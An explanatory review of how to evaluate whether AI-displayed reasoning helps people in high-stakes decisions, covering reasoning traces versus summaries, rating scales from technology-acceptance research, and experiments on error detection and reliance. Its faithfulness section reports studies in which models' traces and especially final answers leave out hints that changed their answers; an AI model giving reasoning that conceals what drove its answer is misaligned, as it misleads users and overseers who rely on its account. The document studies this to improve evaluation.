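# Testing whether AI reasoning is useful and easy to work with in high-stakes decisions

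## What AI reasoning is to its user, and what a study can measure

Many AI systems now show users some reasoning along with an answer. These systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to reply to what a user types. The reasoning is also text the model generates, written as a series of steps that appear to lead to the answer. Doctors, lawyers and others with serious decisions to make can read these steps before they act on the answer. To study whether this helps, researchers often ask participants to rate how useful and how easy to follow the reasoning was. These ratings are easy to collect, but a participant can rate the reasoning highly and still miss a mistake in it.

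Take a hospital doctor whose patient has heart failure and whose kidneys have begun to fail. The doctor asks a language model what to do. It recommends a large volume of intravenous fluid and gives four steps of argument:

1. The patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, has doubled in two days, so this is an acute kidney injury.
2. The kidneys are getting too little blood.
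3. If the kidneys are getting too little blood, the patient must be short of fluid.
4. A patient who is short of fluid needs fluid, quickly and in quantity.

Step 3 is false. A failing heart can leave the kidneys short of blood while the body already holds too much fluid, and extra fluid may then end up in the lungs. Step 3 reads as smoothly as the steps around it, so the wording doesn't reveal the error. The argument is invented, but *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, mentions a language model that gave similar advice, suggesting large-volume infusion for acute kidney injury after heart failure.

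The decision is high-stakes for three reasons. A mistake may leave the patient unable to breathe unaided. It is also hard to reverse, because drugs remove the fluid slowly, and less reliably when the kidneys are failing. And the doctor often cannot check the advice in time, because the fluid has gone in before the next X-ray shows whether the advice was right.

The displayed reasoning matters because of the last of these conditions. A doctor who could look up the right treatment would not need the model's argument for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could not easily check an answer. High-school graduates saw problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers, and judged whether each answer was correct. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually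 not enough to solve the problem themselves. They could lose at most a two-dollar bonus, so the experiment reproduces the inability to check but not the serious or irreversible consequences of a mistake.

### What the user actually sees

The doctor's four steps could come from any of three kinds of text, which look much alike on a screen.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its final answer. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace that the user sees instead. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification the model writes after answering.

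The difference matters when a step is wrong. If step 3 is wrong in the trace, it may have led the model to recommend fluid. If it is wrong in a summary, the summarising may have introduced the error. A wrong step in a post-hoc explanation cannot have led to the recommendation, because the model produced the explanation afterwards.

Three of the largest developers show summaries of the reasoning but withhold the raw trace, at least in the programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies use to build the models into their own software. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return it only on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which dates from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a similar arrangement, with summaries only on request.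 Google's API returns "thought summaries" for its Gemini models, also only when a developer turns them on.

Raw traces are still available elsewhere. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an API that returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return raw traces from gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI does not offer raw traces from its hosted models.

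These documents cover APIs. A chat application may behave differently, and whoever builds a hospital's software chooses what the doctor gets to read. OpenAI says its models' reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a doctor who reads a one-paragraph summary may see very little of it.

Users of all these products see post-hoc explanations, because the answer itself usually includes some justification. A reasoning model, which its developer has trained to write a long trace before answering, normally writes this justification after reaching its conclusion. If the doctor then asks "why fluid?", the reply is another post-hoc explanation.

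The layout of the reasoning also varies. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning trace from its "representation", the form in which a user sees it. The same reasoning can appear as numbered steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a list of smaller problems. A study that reports only that participants "saw the AI's reasoning" therefore omits most of what a reader needs to apply its result.

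### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how far the displayed reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. It is separate from correctness. Even if all four steps were true, the model could have recommended fluid because of something in the patient's file that none of them mentions.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing material to their questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models and counted only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

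Young then extended the test to twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that option, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace acknowledged its dependence on the hint. Traces did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for a leaked answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a false claim that the model had chosen the hinted option before.

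These percentages vary with the test and the scoring method, so none is a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more direct hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint. Classifying the same 10,276 responses a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Despite these differences, the results show that traces quite often leave out something that changed the answer.

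Another of Young's comparisons is more worrying for someone who sees no trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword search is crude (the word "professor" can appear without any admission that the professor's view mattered), but a gap of nearly sixty points is hard to explain by that alone. Suppose the patient's referral letter said that a senior consultant favoured fluid, and this tipped the model's answer. The trace might well mention the letter while the explanation under the recommendation contained only physiology. Young did not test summaries, so we don't know how often they would keep such a mention.

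*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a trace may mention the hint only in a final check of the answer, when the hint played no part in the reasoning. These points seem right, though limited. Hint experiments test for one kind of omission under artificial conditions, and a low score does not make the rest of a trace worthless.

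Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. Afolabi and colleagues, whose work is described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), blanked out the reasoning steps in answers to medical questions one at a time. They counted a step as causal only if the model's answer changed without it. In the kidney case, this test would remove step 3 and check whether the model still recommended fluid. If it did, the recommendation did not depend on that false step. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, models' correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than their incorrect ones. A good exam score is therefore no evidence that the answers depended on the reasoning given with them.

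*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on whether a careful reader could tell from the text of a model's reasoning which steps mattered. The researchers stopped a model at each step of its solution to a mathematics problem and let it continue fifty times from there. The share of continuations that reached the original answer shows how settled that answer was, and a jump in the share from one step to the next shows that the step made a difference. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model looked for its own mistake read almost identically, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed. This is only indirect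 evidence about a doctor, because the judges were language models and the reasoning came from small models, but there is no obvious reason to expect that a doctor reading quickly would do better.

The doctor can still check whether the argument holds. Step 3 is false whether or not it helped produce the answer, and someone who knows about heart failure can see that. But even if all four steps were sound, something else could have driven the recommendation. The recommendation could also be right despite the false step, since bad arguments sometimes have true conclusions. A study therefore has to record participants' judgments of the reasoning and of the answer separately.

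### Four things a study can measure

A study can record what people say about the reasoning, what they do with the answer, which errors they catch, and how good the final decision is.

Studies usually use a questionnaire to record what people *say*. *Perceived usefulness* is how strongly a person believes that using a system improves their performance, and *perceived ease of use* is how strongly they believe that using it is free of effort. Both concepts come from 1980s research on why office workers take up new software. The doctor might strongly agree that the four steps helped and were easy to follow. These answers measure the doctor's beliefs, which matter because people tend to abandon tools they find useless or tiresome.

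*Reliance* is acting on the AI's answer, as observed in behaviour, such as whether the doctor orders the fluid. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Published work does not always use "reliance" in this sense. Lim and colleagues report a reliance score, but it is a rating, because they asked participants how far they would rely on the reasoning when making a decision.

*Error detection* means catching a wrong answer or a faulty piece of reasoning by flagging it. *Error localisation* also requires identifying the step where the reasoning goes wrong, here step 3. To score either, researchers have to know where the mistakes are, so they often use a *planted error*, a known mistake that they put into otherwise correct reasoning. They also have to count each *false alarm*, a flag where there is no error, because a doctor who objected to every recommendation would catch every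 bad one without telling good from bad. Careful studies therefore split performance into *discrimination* (written d′), how well a person separates wrong answers from right ones, and *response bias* (written c), the person's general tendency to accept or to flag regardless of what they are shown.

Last comes the quality of the *decision*: whether the patient gets the right treatment.

On the ward, ratings, reliance and error detection can vary independently. The doctor finds the argument very clear, orders the fluid and misses the error in step 3, so ratings and reliance are high while detection is zero. A colleague who gets the full trace reads pages of it and finds the false step, but rates it tedious and unhelpful. A junior doctor with forty patients that night thinks poorly of the reasoning but follows the advice anyway.

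Catching the error does not guarantee a good outcome either, since a doctor can reject step 3 and then choose a different wrong treatment. The doctor can also make the right decision without catching the error, by skipping the steps and following a cardiologist's advice instead.

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's answers accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 60.4% against 53.8%, because they accepted more correct answers, but they were no better at catching errors. A post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer got the best ratings, with 83.0% of responses calling it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for the trace. Participants who saw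 this explanation also accepted the highest share of wrong answers, 58.0%. With only 25 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The 26.5-point gap in ratings is much larger, and there was no comparable difference in accuracy.

The lower the *base rate of errors*, the share of items shown that are wrong, the more often a user can decide correctly without detecting errors. Palod and colleagues set it at half, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. If a hospital's model gave wrong advice in 5% of cases, a doctor who always accepted its advice would decide correctly 95% of the time without detecting any errors.

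## Asking people how useful and easy to use they find it

The questions researchers ask about usefulness and ease of use mostly come from a study of office software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) wanted to predict which computer systems people would adopt. Researchers already had questionnaires for this but had not validated most of them, and nobody knew how the answers related to whether people used the system.

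Davis defined perceived usefulness as how much people believe a system improves their performance at work, and perceived ease of use as how easy they believe it is to use. He proposed that these two beliefs largely determine whether people accept a system.

### How Davis built and tested the scales

Davis wrote fourteen candidate statements each for usefulness and ease of use, tested them in interviews, and cut each set in stages to six. The usefulness statements cover working faster, job performance, productivity, effectiveness, making the job easier, and overall usefulness. The ease statements cover learning the system, getting it to do what one wants, clear interaction, flexibility, becoming skilful, and overall ease. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "unlikely" to "likely".

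He tested the scales on 152 users of four programs. In the first study, IBM employees rated an email system and a file editor they already had at work. In the second, MBA students tried two graphics programs and predicted whether they would use them in a future job.

Davis first checked reliability, which here means whether the six answers on a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

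α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also agree with the others, because their totals then spread out widely and the fraction becomes small. It is near 0 when the answers are unrelated. Davis found .98 for usefulness and .94 for ease. These values are very high, partly because several of the statements nearly paraphrase one another. They mean that respondents answered consistently, but respondents could still be consistently mistaken about the system.

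Usefulness scores correlated .63 with the use that people reported in the first study and .85 with the use that they predicted in the second. The correlations for ease were .45 and .59. In the first study, usefulness therefore shared about 40% of its variation with reported use, and ease about 20% (the squares of the correlations). Further analysis suggested that ease may increase use mainly by making people find a system more useful.

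Adams, Nelson and Todd repeated the work in 1992 in *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*. They did two studies, one with varied groups of people using email and voice mail, and also found the scales reliable.

The correlations with use are less secure than the reliabilities because, in Davis's studies, the same person rated the program and reported how much they used it. Someone who has just called a program useful may not want to admit they hardly use it. Straub and colleagues checked this in 1995 by comparing people's reports of their voice-mail use with computer records. Usefulness and ease ratings correlated much less strongly with the records than with the reports. For this reason, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a later test with an email system, also measured actual use instead of self-reported use. Anyone who studies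 AI reasoning can easily do the same, since software can log whether a doctor opened the reasoning and for how long.

### From belief to intention to use

Davis's scales are part of a larger theory, the technology acceptance model. In its usual form, beliefs about a system's usefulness and ease of use determine a person's intention to use it, and that intention predicts whether they accept it (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023, *Technology Acceptance Model*).

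Davis tested the chain with Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). They asked 107 MBA students about a word processor after a one-hour introduction and again 14 weeks later. Students' intentions to use it correlated only .35 with later use when measured after the introduction, but .63 with use when measured at the end of the 14 weeks. By then, how useful students found the word processor explained more than half of the variation in their intentions, and the small initial effect of how easy they found it had faded. What students thought other people wanted them to do made no difference.

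The .35 is a concern for short studies. A participant who reads five pieces of AI reasoning in one sitting has roughly as much experience with it as those students had after their first hour. Their ratings reflect first impressions, and the ease rating in particular may change once they have learned where to look.

In 2003 Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and Davis compared eight models of this kind and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). They called usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease of use "effort expectancy". They added social influence (whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the system) and facilitating conditions (the equipment and support that make use possible). In UTAUT, the two expectancies and social influence affect whether people intend to use a system. Their intention, together with facilitating conditions,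 affects whether they use it. The strength of these effects varies with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

The additions are quite important in the kidney case. A junior doctor may read the AI's reasoning because the consultant expects it, or ignore it because it is three clicks away from the patient's record. A hospital that measured only usefulness and ease of use could wrongly attribute either behaviour to the reasoning itself.

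### What the scales are valid for

Davis validated his scales against whether people use a system, but did not test whether they were right when they used it. This matters little with a text editor, because the user can see whether the letter came out as intended, but the doctor in the kidney case has no such check before acting.

Suppose that a new layout raises usefulness ratings and that, as the model predicts, doctors then act on the AI's advice more often. If 5% of the advice is wrong, they will also act on more wrong advice, unless the layout helps them spot it. The scale would still have worked as Davis designed it to. It suits questions such as whether doctors will keep a reasoning panel switched on after a trial ends, but testing whether they can tell step 3 from a true step requires a different measure. Palod and colleagues' best-rated explanation did not help with that distinction.

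Benbasat and Barki argued in 2007 that the acceptance model had created an "illusion of progress", because many studies confirmed that people use what they find useful while few examined what makes a system useful. An extension of the model by Venkatesh and Davis in 2000 partly answers this criticism by tracing perceived usefulness to factors such as the system's relevance to the job and the quality of its output. But "output quality" in the extended model is still the user's perception, so it cannot show whether a recommendation was correct.

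Researchers also dispute how much the model explains. Legris, Ingham and Collerette reviewed the evidence in 2003 and estimated that the original and extended models explain about 40% of a system's use. Supporters cite UTAUT, which explained about 70% of the variation in intention to use in its first tests. The two figures are not comparable, because intention is easier to predict from a questionnaire than use itself.

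Segars and Grover reanalysed the data from the 1992 replication and argued that the usefulness items measure two things, usefulness and effectiveness. A doctor could easily rate AI reasoning low on the items about speed and high on those about quality, because reading it carefully may take longer but improve the decision. Studies of telemedicine have found that ease of use matters less to people's intention to use a technology than the model implies, which is a reason for caution in applying the model to doctors. Goodhue and Thompson argued in 1995 that a technology improves performance only if people use it and it fits their task.

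Davis promised a measure of acceptance and supplied one. His scales are short and reliable, and many researchers have repeated his tests. But people misuse a usefulness score when they treat it as evidence that a system helped.

### Other questionnaires

Several other instruments are in common use, and they capture different things.

| Instrument | Format | What it captures | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
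| Davis's two scales | 12 statements, 7 points | Beliefs about performance and effort | To predict whether people will take up a tool |
| System Usability Scale | 10 statements, 5 points | Usability of a whole product | To compare two complete applications |
| NASA-TLX | 6 ratings of a task | Mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, self-rated performance | To find out what checking the reasoning costs people |
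| Explanation satisfaction scale | 8 statements, 5 points | Whether an explanation feels adequate | To compare versions of the reasoning |
| Jian trust scale | 12 statements, 7 points | General trust and distrust of a system | To follow trust over repeated use |
| Single items | 1 question, often 5 or 7 points | One narrow impression | To get a rating after every case |

John Brooke's System Usability Scale alternates positive and negative statements so that a respondent who agrees with everything does not get a high score. The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating of a positive statement, subtracts each rating of a negative statement from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. Someone who answers 3 throughout therefore scores 50 out of 100. The score is not a percentage, and ordinary products average in the high sixties. The statements concern the whole system, so a slow login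 can lower the score as much as a confusing argument can. The scale is therefore a poor choice for comparing a trace with a summary inside the same application.

NASA-TLX began in aviation research, and Hart and Staveland published it in 1988. In the full version, respondents also compare the six dimensions in pairs to show which ones mattered most, and the researcher weights the ratings accordingly. Many researchers skip the weighting and take a plain average. A low workload rating isn't always good, because a doctor who skims the four steps and orders the fluid will report much less effort than one who stops at step 3 and looks up the physiology. Researchers therefore need to record what people did as well as how they rated their workload.

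Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale comes closest to the subject of AI reasoning. Respondents rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough, whether it helps them understand how the system works, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system. The last item records only whether people feel able to judge, so it doesn't measure whether they can detect errors. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as one measure among several and recommend testing understanding and performance separately.

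Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale, from 2000, has five statements about distrust (for example, that the system is deceptive) and seven about trust (for example, that it is dependable). A researcher can't interpret the score without knowing how often the system is right, because high trust in an unreliable system is a problem. The statements are also about the system in general, and a doctor can trust a model overall but reject a particular piece of its advice.

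Studies of AI reasoning often use a single item instead, as Palod and colleagues did to measure helpfulness. A single item takes a few seconds, so participants can answer it after every case without tiring. But researchers can't compute alpha from one item, or tell from the data whether respondents read the question differently.

### Rating four kinds of reasoning

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used single items and part of NASA-TLX to compare four kinds of reasoning. Developers train small language models on the reasoning traces of larger ones, and often assume that good training material should also make sense to people. The researchers tested that assumption in two parts, one with models and one with human readers.

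They took questions about events that overlap in time, which a reader can answer from a short list of facts about a person. For these questions they assembled four kinds of text:

- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model
- post-hoc explanations, also by GPT-4o-mini
- correct traces, which an algorithm produced by picking out the relevant facts from the passage

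For the first half, they trained four small models on each kind. Training on the raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four, and the correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

For the second half, the researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned 25 to each kind of text. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but the methods describe 100 people in four.) Most participants had a university degree. Each participant saw five questions with the facts, the answer and the reasoning, and the questions were the same for every group. After each question, they rated six statements from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated mental demand, effort and frustration, three of the six NASA-TLX dimensions, also from 1 to 5.

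The raw traces came out worst on every statement and had the highest workload:

| | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

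The raw traces averaged about 3.4 across all six statements. That is still above the midpoint, so people found them hard work but not unintelligible. Readers rated the correct traces as more effort (2.86) than the summaries (2.39) or the explanations (2.17), so the correct traces were not the easiest in every respect.

Bhambri and colleagues describe the workload figures as medians, but they are probably means. The form allowed only whole numbers and each group had 25 people, so a median would have to be a whole number. The significance tests are also odd. The raw traces differed significantly from all three alternatives on effort and frustration, but on mental demand they differed significantly only from the correct traces. The differences from the summaries (p = .055) and the explanations (p = .21) were not significant. Yet 4.65 against 2.9 is a very large gap on a five-point scale, and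 groups of 25 should be enough to detect it easily. Either the averages or the tests may contain a mistake. The ranking of raw traces as the hardest to read is probably right, because it appears on so many items, but I would not rely on the exact size of the mental-demand gap.

Length could also explain much of the result. R1's traces are often very long, while the summaries had a 100-word limit. The raw traces may have scored badly because they digress and backtrack, or just because they were so long. Telling these explanations apart would require another condition, such as a well-organized trace as long as R1's.

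Such ratings can fail to measure what they seem to measure. For one item, participants rated whether the text had helped them see why the model reached its conclusion. The correct traces scored highest, at 4.86, although an algorithm had built them from the passage. The post-hoc explanations scored 4.29, although GPT-4o-mini had written them about R1's reasoning. Participants could not see what had produced an answer, so they could only rate how plausible the text looked. The paper also labels two items "faithfulness", but these concern gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the given facts, not whether the text reflects what produced the answer.

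Participants never had to decide whether an answer was right, so the study supports only the conclusion that, on easy questions, lay readers find summaries, explanations and short correct traces more comfortable than raw R1 traces. Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing explanations for users separately from the traces that help models perform. That makes sense for comfort, but their data can't show whether the more comfortable text makes mistakes easier or harder to find.

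### Adapting the items: a worked example

Davis wrote his statements about whole programs, so a study of AI reasoning has to reword them. "I find the AI useful" won't do, because a doctor may be rating the recommendation and not the argument beneath it. Suppose that five doctors read the kidney case and rate these six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- **U1:** Reading this reasoning would make me more effective at deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.
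- **U2:** Reading this reasoning would improve my treatment decisions.
- **U3:** I would find reasoning like this useful in my work.
- **E1:** I understood what each step was claiming.
- **E2:** It was easy to find the part I wanted to check.
- **E3:** Reading the reasoning took little effort.

These items leave out Davis's statement about working faster, since a slower decision may be a better one here. E1 also doesn't use the phrase "I could follow how each step led to the next", because a doctor who noticed that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 would have to disagree with it, even if the text was easy to read.

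The doctors also rate a vaguer statement, "The reasoning made sense", and a separate one, "The recommendation is right". All the numbers are invented.

| Doctor | U1, U2, U3 | Usefulness | E1, E2, E3 | Ease | "Made sense" | "Is right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 6 | 5.3 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.7 | 5 | 6 |
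| D | 2, 3, 2 | 2.3 | 2, 3, 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 4, 5, 4 | 4.3 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 5 | 5 |

Each doctor's score is the average of the three items, and the group averages are 4.9 for usefulness and 4.3 for ease. For usefulness, the variances of the three items add up to 9.0 and the variance of the doctors' totals is 25.2, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 9.0/25.2), or about .96. Alpha for ease is also .96. Five doctors are far too few for a stable estimate, but the calculation is the same for two hundred. A researcher has to calculate alpha for their own questionnaire, because Davis's values of .98 and .94 apply to his wording and his twelve items.

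Across the five doctors, scores for "The reasoning made sense" correlate .92 with the belief that the recommendation is right and only .20 with the ease score, although the statement seems to be about ease. Doctor C struggled with the text but believed the advice, and gave the statement a 5. Doctor B read the text without difficulty but saw that step 3 was false, and gave the statement a 2. A researcher who had asked only this vague question would wrongly conclude that C found the reasoning easier than B did. Words such as "clear", "logical" and "convincing" carry the same risk, so it is safer to ask separately what the text was like to read and whether the advice is right.

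Even a better-worded question about usefulness doesn't measure accuracy. A and B gave the reasoning identical scores for usefulness and ease, but B found it useful because it exposed the mistake, while A found it useful because it seemed to confirm the advice, and ordered the fluid.

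## Choosing the decision, the participants and what is at stake

Doctors A and B gave the AI's reasoning identical ratings, but A ordered the fluid and B saw the mistake. To find out which of them is typical, a researcher has to give participants a decision to make and score it. The results depend on how close the task is to a real decision, whether participants can check the AI's answer, what they know that the AI doesn't, and what consequences they face for a mistake.

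### A real decision or a stand-in

Studies of AI explanations often replace the decision with a stand-in, called a proxy task. In a common version, participants read an explanation and predict the AI's answer. This is quick to run and tests whether people understand how the system behaves. It would be nearly useless in the kidney case, because anyone who reads the four steps can predict that the AI will recommend fluid, so A and B would get the same score.

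Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a stand-in carry over to a real decision. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered, and got 6 of the 24 wrong. It came with one of two explanations:

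- **Examples:** four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar.
- **Ingredients:** a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

Either kind could reveal an error. For example, a plate of churros might appear beside pictures of sweet potato fries, or the list for a plate of apples and beets might include avocado and bacon.

In the stand-in experiment, 183 online workers saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second experiment, 102 online workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI and 19 saw only the AI's answers. The other 65 saw the answers with explanations, which were examples for half of the session and ingredients for the other half.

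| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in: predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Stand-in: would prefer to use this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, most people also trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more and found it more helpful, although they caught fewer of its errors. Since each question had only two possible answers, 48% correct means they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers. A designer who relied on the ratings from the real task would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors. The ratings from the stand-in task happened to favour the better explanation, but the scores from that task did not show a difference between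 the two.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in the stand-in task but can skip it when they have a decision to make. Participants in the stand-in task had found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people doing the real task may have accepted the AI's answer to save effort. The experiment didn't measure how closely anyone read the explanations, so this remains a hypothesis.

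A small follow-up study is consistent with this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people did in the stand-in task. Talking may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, though they may also have differed from the online workers. Asking people to think aloud is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will read an AI's reasoning unprompted.

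The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the experiments differed in more than the task, since participants saw the true fat content only in the stand-in, which paid $2 while the real task paid $5. The explanations were pictures and short lists, much simpler than a language model's reasoning. The most important finding for later studies comes from the real task alone, where the same 65 people preferred one explanation but caught more errors with the other.

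### Whether participants can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding a route. By contrast, when an AI judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the user still has to read the review to check the judgment.

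Some checks can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. If the route it draws crosses a wall, its argument fails, but there may be another way through. The question also determines what the AI has to show. If the user has to find the nearest of three exits, one route is not enough, and Fok and Weld conjecture that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each.

The kidney case has the same difficulty. A doctor who sees that step 3 is false knows that the argument fails, but still doesn't know which treatment is right. A display that also gave the argument for withholding fluid would be closer to the three routes.

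Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests, because Fok and Weld could already see the results when they classified the studies, and five successes are not many.

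They argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. An explanation the model wrote afterwards is good enough if the reader can check it. Faithfulness may still help someone learn over time where a system tends to go wrong.

Whether a reader can verify an answer also depends on what the reader knows. A cardiologist may know that fluid is the wrong treatment before reading step 1, and may then ignore the reasoning. A first-year student may read every word and be unable to tell that step 3 is false. A study would mostly measure medical knowledge with the cardiologist and the persuasiveness of the text with the student. Persuasiveness can be worth measuring, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who could not verify the answers.

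To test whether a display helps people catch errors, a researcher needs participants who can judge the steps in the reasoning but can't reliably solve the problem alone. Two short pretests can identify them. In the first, candidates solve similar cases without any AI. Those who solve nearly every case have little to gain from the reasoning. In the second, candidates judge single statements out of context, such as "if the kidneys are getting too little blood, the patient must be short of fluid". Those who have to guess are unlikely to find a false step.

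In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, people without AI scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, no better than guessing, so they evidently couldn't estimate fat content. But telling churros from sweet potato fries takes no knowledge of nutrition, which may be why the pictures helped them catch errors.

Participants who can't check an answer may also be behaving sensibly when they accept a wrong one. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is the better policy, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better, not by how the case turned out. Overreliance is still worth counting because it harms patients, but a high count doesn't prove that participants were careless, especially if the researcher told them the AI was usually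 right.

### Comparing the team with the better of its members

In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, people who saw explanations got 74% of the plates right, compared with 46% for people without AI. The AI alone got 75%, so participants would have done about as well by copying all its answers.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in other studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. If a study reports only the first two figures, readers may credit the explanations with a gain that people could have got by following the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for *complementary performance*, where the team (a person who decides with an AI's advice) does better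 than either the person or the AI alone.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that a person working with the AI had a fair chance of doing better than either alone. The questions were 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 20 logic questions from practice material for the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The three tasks had 1,626 participants in total, about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared a short written argument.

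Teams of people and AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve the teams' accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of that answer scored 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled. On the book reviews, the explanation helped somewhat even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

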